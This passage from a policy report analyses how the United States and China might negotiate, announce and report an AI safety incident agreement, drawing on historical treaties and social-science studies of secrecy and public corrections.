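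Hiding the models' names stops readers from ranking them, as they could when OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's products. It also makes the results less useful to anyone choosing a model and harder for outsiders to check. These drawbacks are acceptable when the purpose is to improve testing methods, but not when the public needs to know whether a particular system is dangerous. The written warnings alone would face a harder test between Washington and Beijing than they have so far, because the members were on friendly terms and had little reason to use the results against one another.

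### Taking "safety" out of the name

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December, the institutes' international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the network's new name to its long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

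MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Politico had treated the British institute's new name as deference to the American vice president, under the headline "Britain dances to JD Vance's tune as it renames AI institute". Siddiqui and colleagues cite the Politico headline and also observe that the Trump administration avoided the word "safety", so the political reading of the new names was plausible.

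The names are weaker evidence about the work. The report by Seah and colleagues appeared under the network's new name but still describes the exercise as one on "agentic safety". The members later met in Seoul and published a document on best practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. But they had tested the agents before the network changed its name, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no joint exercise published since. That gap is stronger evidence than the new name for the view that the members have lost interest in safety testing.

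The United States also took no part in the third exercise, which could look like a withdrawal. But the hacking tests used software from the American institute, and the British announcement in December still listed the United States as a member.

The new name probably describes the network better. Readers may expect something called a safety institute to certify models as safe, an impression the network's February 2025 report tried to prevent. If the founders had chosen the duller name in 2024, nobody would have inferred anything about Washington from it. Negotiators should name an agreement after its activity from the start, because changing the name later can itself become a political signal.

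### When vague wording is worth having

A government that insists on defining every term precisely may well end up with no agreement. Suppose a text has eight terms and the negotiators have a 90% chance of settling each one. If the chances are independent and a single failure ends the talks, they will finish the text only 43% of the time. Leaving three of the terms vague raises this to 59%. Real negotiators have better odds than these because they can trade one term for another.

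Constructive ambiguity has rescued important agreements. In 1971 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union could not agree whether their talks about Berlin concerned the whole city or only its western part, so they signed an agreement that referred to "the relevant area". The agreement helped keep the routes to West Berlin open until the end of the Cold War. Its wording was vague only about the city's status, which nobody needed to settle that year. Annexes and later German agreements set out in detail how people and goods would cross East Germany, because border guards had to deal with that traffic every day.

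United Nations Security Council Resolution 242 worked out worse. After the 1967 war, it called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", without saying whether this meant all of them. The wording allowed a unanimous vote, but it left open the main question the parties had to act on, which was how much land Israel should return. They have argued ever since about the missing "the" before "territories".

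Broad statements about AI are mostly harmless because, as with the Berlin wording, no duty officer will ever have to apply them. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes an example from the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which the United States and China both signed: "Substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". Such wording is also poor evidence of agreement. When Siddiqui and colleagues compared the two governments' promises to work with other countries on AI, they found the wording too broad to tell whether the governments meant the same thing.

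Vague wording can also be honest early in a negotiation, when neither side knows enough to define its terms. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told VOA that the most realistic goal for the US–China talks was to begin discussing how each country sees the risks. It is reasonable to start with a vague sentence and a date for filling in the details, but the sentence becomes less useful if the date passes without them.

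Ambiguity is therefore acceptable when nobody has to act on the words soon and both governments know that they read them differently. It can also work when the parties meet regularly to settle disputes, as the two navies did over what counted as staying "well clear". Ambiguity is dangerous when an official has to decide within hours whether the words apply. In that case, governments that can't agree should say so in the text: "The parties have not agreed whether this covers operations that a government has ordered." The agreement will look less impressive when it is announced, but neither side can later claim that the other broke a promise on this point.

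## Announcing and reporting a safety agreement

In January 1918 President Woodrow Wilson put "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" first among his Fourteen Points for ending the First World War. A year later he negotiated much of the peace privately in Paris with the leaders of Britain, France and Italy. He had already explained that he objected to secret agreements but not to private discussions.

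Governments that negotiate about AI safety can decide separately whether to open their talks, publish the terms, and disclose the warnings they later send each other. The most practical choice is usually to negotiate in private, publish every term, and report the number of warnings sent while keeping each warning confidential.

Rival companies that meet privately about safety may be suspected of discussing prices or release dates, so they should bring lawyers to the meetings and publish what they decide.

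### Bargaining behind closed doors

In *Open-door or closed-door?*, Stasavage (2004) used a game-theoretic model to compare public and private bargaining. A negotiator whose own side is watching has a reason to posture, because an early concession can look disloyal even when it is sensible. In private she can concede without that worry, but the public then finds it harder to tell whether she served its interests. Stasavage found support for the model in eighteenth-century disputes about opening parliaments to the public and in a later dispute about the European Union's Council of Ministers. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* similarly argues that less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively when the people they represent can watch, because they want to look skilled.

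Suppose Beijing wants each government to report AI break-ins within six hours, and Washington first offers 24. The American negotiator thinks six hours is reasonable. If reporters are following every offer, moving from 24 to six will look like a defeat, so she may hold out until the talks end with no deadline. If the talks are private, she can accept six hours, and the public will judge the deadline without knowing who conceded.

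At a 2017 conference, researchers ran an experiment on private and public negotiation with 208 American state legislators and 141 staff members. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC) quotes one person they surveyed as saying that compromise was hard when legislators "stick to what voters understand (talking points)".

Opening meetings to the public may also just move the bargaining elsewhere. *Negotiating with your mouth full*, which examines meetings in the Council of the European Union from 1990 to 2019, argues that as formal meetings become public, negotiators have a reason to take sensitive subjects into informal breaks. Outsiders then see less of the real discussion, even though they see more of the formal meeting. Being observed can also make technical committees less effective. In the laboratory experiment in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2015), committees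 whose members worried about their reputations pooled their information less well when others could observe them. Engineers working out why a warning arrived late should probably meet in private.

Privacy is also useful for complaints. If Washington publicly threatens to suspend an incident channel because Beijing hid a break-in, the threat is credible because the president would look weak if he dropped it. But Chinese leaders would then look weak if they complied. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) models a crisis in which both leaders have an audience at home. In the model, a private threat is less credible than a public one but can be equally effective, because the leader who gives way escapes punishment at home. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) summarises the argument as being about not arousing public sentiment in the threatened state.

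Kurizaki's example is the dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada. According to archive summaries listed with Hay's *Telegram from John Hay to Joseph Hodges Choate* (1903), President Theodore Roosevelt wanted the British to understand that he might act alone if the talks failed. He sent such warnings in private letters. A tribunal then decided mostly in America's favour when its British member sided with the three Americans against the two Canadians. The British government could present the result as a legal judgment, which would have been much harder after a public ultimatum.

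*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), a survey experiment with American citizens, found public threats slightly more effective than private ones at showing resolve. This is consistent with Kurizaki, who accepted that private threats are less credible and was interested in whether the other leader would be able to give way.

Officials may learn more from private messages than ordinary citizens do. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63 and found that private Soviet statements affected the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than public ones, which were noisier signals. Actions affected it most. The study covers one crisis seen from one capital, but it suggests that Washington and Beijing should give precise assurances privately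 rather than expect the other side to find them in speeches.

### When a secret comes out

The public is less supportive of private talks than negotiators are. *Estimating the causal effect of transparency on policy evaluations* describes a German survey experiment, run after a technical trade negotiation had set off large protests. In it, an agreement from non-transparent talks was almost 16% less likely to win approval than an otherwise identical one from transparent talks.

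Public tolerance of secret negotiations depends partly on the reason for secrecy. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick 2023) reports a survey experiment on American adults that varied the government's justification. Respondents generally disliked secret negotiations, but they were more tolerant when secrecy protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less tolerant when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. Yet in Stasavage's model, private bargaining works largely because it lets governments avoid that criticism. A government can honestly say that privacy makes agreement easier, but it loses this defence if a leaked memo shows that it was hiding from the legislature.

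A leak also makes people wonder what else the government hid. Suppose a citizen thinks an agreement has a 30% chance of containing a serious concession, and that governments hide 60% of agreements with such concessions and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 100 agreements, governments would hide 18 with concessions and seven without, so learning that an agreement was secret should raise her estimate from 30% to 72%. Even if the leaked page describes a harmless hotline, she can reasonably suspect that other pages are still secret.

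People can be more forgiving of a secret operation if it succeeds. For *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick ran three experiments in November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults. Respondents read about two foreign crises in which the United States helped rebels. The government told the public about one operation and kept the other secret. Respondents rated their approval from 1 to 7 before and after learning whether each operation had worked.

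| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before the outcome | Effect of secrecy after the outcome | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary secrecy | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| Secrecy, with some respondents told that most of the public opposed intervening | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| Secrecy that military experts said would make no difference | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

Helping rebels is very different from signing a hotline agreement, so the exact numbers won't carry over. But the third row is still a useful warning, because secrecy was most unpopular when it served no purpose. It would also be hard for an incident channel to benefit from success, because its best result is a crisis that never happens. If nobody reports such results, the public will judge a leaked channel the way Myrick's respondents judged an operation whose outcome they didn't yet know.

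Secrecy can help negotiators reach an agreement and still be a bad choice for the terms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 attempts at open talks would produce 40 agreements and 100 attempts at private talks would produce 60. If the governments keep the terms secret, half of the 60 leak and half of the leaked ones collapse, which leaves 45. If they publish the terms at signing, resentment about the private talks destroys only six, which leaves 54. If leaks destroyed more than two-thirds of the agreements they exposed, private talks with secret terms would leave fewer agreements than open talks.

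### One text, one name and one hour

In April 2015 Iran and six world powers announced the outline of a nuclear agreement in Lausanne. Iran's foreign minister and the European Union's foreign policy chief read a short joint statement, and the White House published its own, much longer fact sheet. The Iranians described faster and more complete sanctions relief than the Americans did. Within hours Iran's foreign minister complained on Twitter that the Americans were using fact sheets as "spin".

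A single agreed text prevents this kind of dispute, or at least confines it to the meaning of words both sides accepted. It takes longer to negotiate, and neither government can describe the result in its own preferred terms. If the governments can't agree on a name, as happened with "super intelligence" in 2026, they can print both names in both versions with a note that the two mean the same thing here.

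If both governments release the text at the same moment, neither can set the headlines by publishing first. In summer, 8 a.m. in Washington is 8 p.m. in Beijing, which is convenient enough for both. However, either government can then delay the other's release, so they should agree beforehand that if a substantial part leaks, both will publish the whole text within two hours.

### Saying what was not agreed

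President John F. Kennedy announced the treaty banning most nuclear tests in a televised address in July 1963. "This treaty is not the millennium," he said, adding that it would not resolve all conflicts, end communist ambitions or reduce the need for arms. The Senate approved it two months later by 80 votes to 19. Other factors helped the treaty pass, but his frankness about its limits clearly didn't prevent its approval.

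For the many people who will read only the announcement, a published list of what an agreement leaves out serves the same purpose as exclusions in the text. Governments announcing an incident channel, for example, might state that they did not agree to slow AI development, change export controls or report their own intelligence operations. Critics will quote the list as a record of failure, but they would probably have noticed the omissions anyway.

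Both governments should publish the same list of questions the agreement leaves open. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles but couldn't agree on how large a missile had to be to count as "heavy". The Americans issued their own definition. The Soviets hadn't accepted it and later deployed a larger missile, the SS-19, which American critics called a violation. A joint statement that the question was still open would have made that accusation harder to support.

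### Who speaks and who hears first

Technical officials make good spokespeople because they know what the agreement requires and have less to gain from calling it historic. They should also settle the details before leaders meet. Discussing Trump's proposed talks with North Korea's leader, Katagiri and Min warned that talks that begin between leaders are less likely to be truly private and more likely to turn into posturing.

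*Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel 2022) argues that a government with hostile plans hampers itself by looking cooperative, because it must restrict what its own officials tell one another. The harder this is, the more its friendly manner reveals about its intentions. By extension, a government may also be a little more believable if it lets several engineers answer unscripted questions about a channel than if it sends a single minister. However, the engineers may answer political questions badly, and a president can still give a different account that evening.

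Advance briefings keep allies and legislators from learning about an agreement from the news. In July 1971 the Japanese government had less than an hour's notice that Nixon would visit China, although Japan had followed Washington's policy of isolating Beijing. Allies also have practical reasons to distrust private deals. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of disputes at the World Trade Organization, argues that private negotiations let governments strike bargains at the expense of others. An ally that has read the whole text can check whether the deal was struck at its expense.

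Someone who dislikes the agreement may leak it. In 2012 the Associated Press obtained a document about Iran's nuclear programme from officials of a country critical of that programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) reported speculation in Vienna that the leakers wanted to stop Washington from negotiating with Tehran. Briefing people only two days before the announcement, and giving them the complete text, limits what a selective leak can achieve. Allies can't change the terms that late, so officials should hear any serious objections earlier, without showing a draft.

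### Correcting your own side

After dining with Xi in Buenos Aires in December 2018, Trump wrote on Twitter that China had agreed to "reduce and remove" tariffs on American cars. The next day his economic adviser, Larry Kudlow, said there was no specific agreement yet. China announced a temporary cut about two weeks later. Until then, reporters had two American accounts of the agreement and no joint text to check them against.

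A government should correct its own leader quickly because the other side may otherwise rely on what he said, or later accuse him of breaking his word. The correction will embarrass him, and advisers may stay silent to protect their jobs. Correcting him is easier if he approves the procedure for corrections before the signing, when nobody has made a mistake yet.

People may worry that a denial will only draw attention to the mistake, and psychologists have good reason to think corrections are imperfect. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read that a warehouse fire had started near a closet containing paint and gas cylinders. A later message said the closet had been empty. Many still blamed the paint and gas, but fewer did so if they also learned of another possible cause, such as arson. A correction should therefore state the true terms as well as saying that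 the leader's version was wrong.

The stronger fear, that corrections make people believe the mistake more firmly, looks overstated. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections of politicians' claims on more than 10,000 Americans across 52 issues and found no such effect. Still, officials needn't answer every exaggerated headline. They should always correct a leader's mistake, because people can mistake a leader's words for policy, but should ignore an obscure website's unless larger outlets repeat it.

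Some people will not care what an agreement's terms say, so a careful correction of a misreading is meant for those who haven't made up their minds. Chaudoin (2012) found in a survey experiment on trade agreements that respondents who already had a view on free trade reacted little to news that a policy broke an agreement. A senator who opposes all cooperation with China will probably react just as little to a correction.

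### Reports of use

Regular reports keep outsiders from taking silence as proof that a channel has failed or that the governments are hiding something. They also give the public some outcomes to judge. The navies' annual reviews served a similar purpose for officers after 1972, although outsiders saw little of them.

Reports could expose secrets, such as how a victim detected an intruder or which hospital still uses weak passwords. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) studied this problem in nuclear inspections. Governments often want to reveal intelligence about another country's violations but fear exposing how they got it. An international organisation can help by analysing the evidence and acting on it while keeping the source secret. Carnegie and Carson found that when the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared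 more and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. However, this protection also gave governments subtle influence over the agency and conflicted with its commitment to openness.

Governments can also publish the number of messages they exchange without publishing the messages themselves. Under the New START nuclear treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their missiles and bombers, and the State Department published the running count. The count showed that the treaty was working from day to day, although this didn't stop Russia from suspending its participation in 2023. Aviation is a model for publishing more detail. American pilots report mistakes to a system run by NASA rather than by the aviation regulator, and the system's staff remove identifying details before adding reports to a public database.

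Reports of failures are more delicate. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), the same two political scientists argued that publicising violations can weaken a rule by showing how common they are and by making other states feel more threatened. They found that the United States had sometimes kept quiet about other countries' nuclear efforts for these reasons. By the same logic, a report that half of all AI warnings arrived late might persuade both governments to stop trying to send them on time. But leaving out late warnings would make the report worthless, and if the omission leaked, it would do more damage than publishing the figure. The better compromise is to publish the share that arrived late, explain what the offices are changing, and discuss individual cases in private.

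### How well the evidence supports each practice

| Practice | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private talks, published terms | Experiments, formal models and case comparison | The experiments were about trade, covert action and negotiations in general |
| Single text and name | Case comparison, mainly Lima in 2024 against Lausanne in 2015 and Shenzhen in 2026 | Governments that agree on a text may simply disagree less |
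| Simultaneous release | Expert judgement | Hard to separate from having a single text |
| List of what was not agreed | Case comparison, from 1963 and 1972 | Very few cases |
| Technical spokespeople | Expert judgement, with some support from the naval agreement | Navies may be unusual |
| Advance briefing | Case comparison, including Japan in 1971 and the nuclear laboratory exchanges | Allies and legislators may object for other reasons |
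| Prompt correction | Experiments | They tested corrections of news and political claims, not of agreements |
| Reports of use | Case comparison, mainly from nuclear inspections | A bilateral channel has no independent agency |

Evidence graded "Experiment" in this table isn't always the strongest. *Bringing the Public Back In* argues that foreign policy survey experiments overstate effects because respondents get information in unrealistic conditions and often lack relevant prior beliefs. A case comparison involves real governments and real consequences, but something other than the announcement may explain the difference between the cases. Expert judgement is enough to justify trying a simultaneous release, because it takes so little effort.

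### An invented agreement, from the last week to the first year

In a hypothetical case, the United States and China plan to sign an incident agreement on Thursday 3 June. Under it, each country must warn the other within six hours of learning that an AI agent run from its territory has broken into the other's systems and done damage.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Thursday 27 May | The two offices that will run the channel settle the English and Chinese texts, the name and a joint list of what was not agreed. The president and his staff approve a procedure for corrections. |
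| Tuesday 1 June | American officials show the complete text to senior legislators from both parties and to close allies. Chinese officials brief the ministries and partners they choose. |
| Thursday 3 June, 8 a.m. in Washington | Both governments publish the text and the list. The heads of the two offices answer questions. |
| Friday 4 June, 7 p.m. | The president says on television, "China has agreed to keep its AI out of our computers." |
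| Friday 4 June, 9 p.m. | The White House publishes a correction. The American office sends it to the Chinese office with a short private note. |
| July | The offices exchange a test message and announce that it arrived. |
| December | A newspaper learns of a warning about a hospital. Both offices confirm that they used the channel and that the hospital is working again, but give no technical details. |
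| 3 June the next year | The governments publish their first joint annual report. |

The president's sentence is an easy but serious mistake. The agreement requires a warning after a break-in, but he has described it as a promise that there will be no break-ins. When China sends its first warning, as the agreement requires, his critics will say that it has broken its word.

The correction could read: "Each country will warn the other within six hours of learning that an AI agent from its territory has broken into the other's systems and done damage. The agreement can't prevent every break-in. The president's remark this evening went further than the text." This puts the true terms first and doesn't repeat the mistaken sentence. In the private note, Washington tells Beijing that it isn't claiming a new promise, so the Chinese foreign ministry has less reason to issue its own denial.

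His advisers might reply that a president who can't announce a victory won't sign the agreement at all. They have a point, because signing it uses up political capital and voters rarely reward a reporting deadline. But he can claim a success that is in the text: "If an AI from China gets into an American hospital, Beijing now has to tell us within six hours of finding out." That sentence is twice as long as the one he used, but it is easy to follow and most people would value the promise. He can also truthfully say that no earlier president obtained it. Overstating the agreement might get him a better headline for one evening, but it would leave him with an awkward explanation to give when the first warning comes.

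The annual report needs equal care. Suppose the two offices sent 25 warnings in the first year, 20 of them within six hours. In another 15 cases, the victim's government found the break-in and asked about it first. The sender gave the first warning in 25 of 40 known cases, or about 63%. In the second year, the offices sent 50 warnings and the victim's government asked first in only ten cases, so the share rose to 83%.

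Known cases rose by half, from 40 to 60, and some of that rise could come from better detection. But a newspaper that saw only the number of warnings could report that AI attacks had doubled. The report should print all of these figures together, starting with the share of cases in which the sender gave the first warning. It should also combine the two countries' totals. If the public version said that American agents caused 18 of the first 25 incidents, the United States would look worse for having reported honestly and might send fewer warnings the next year. Legislators can see the separate figures in a closed briefing.
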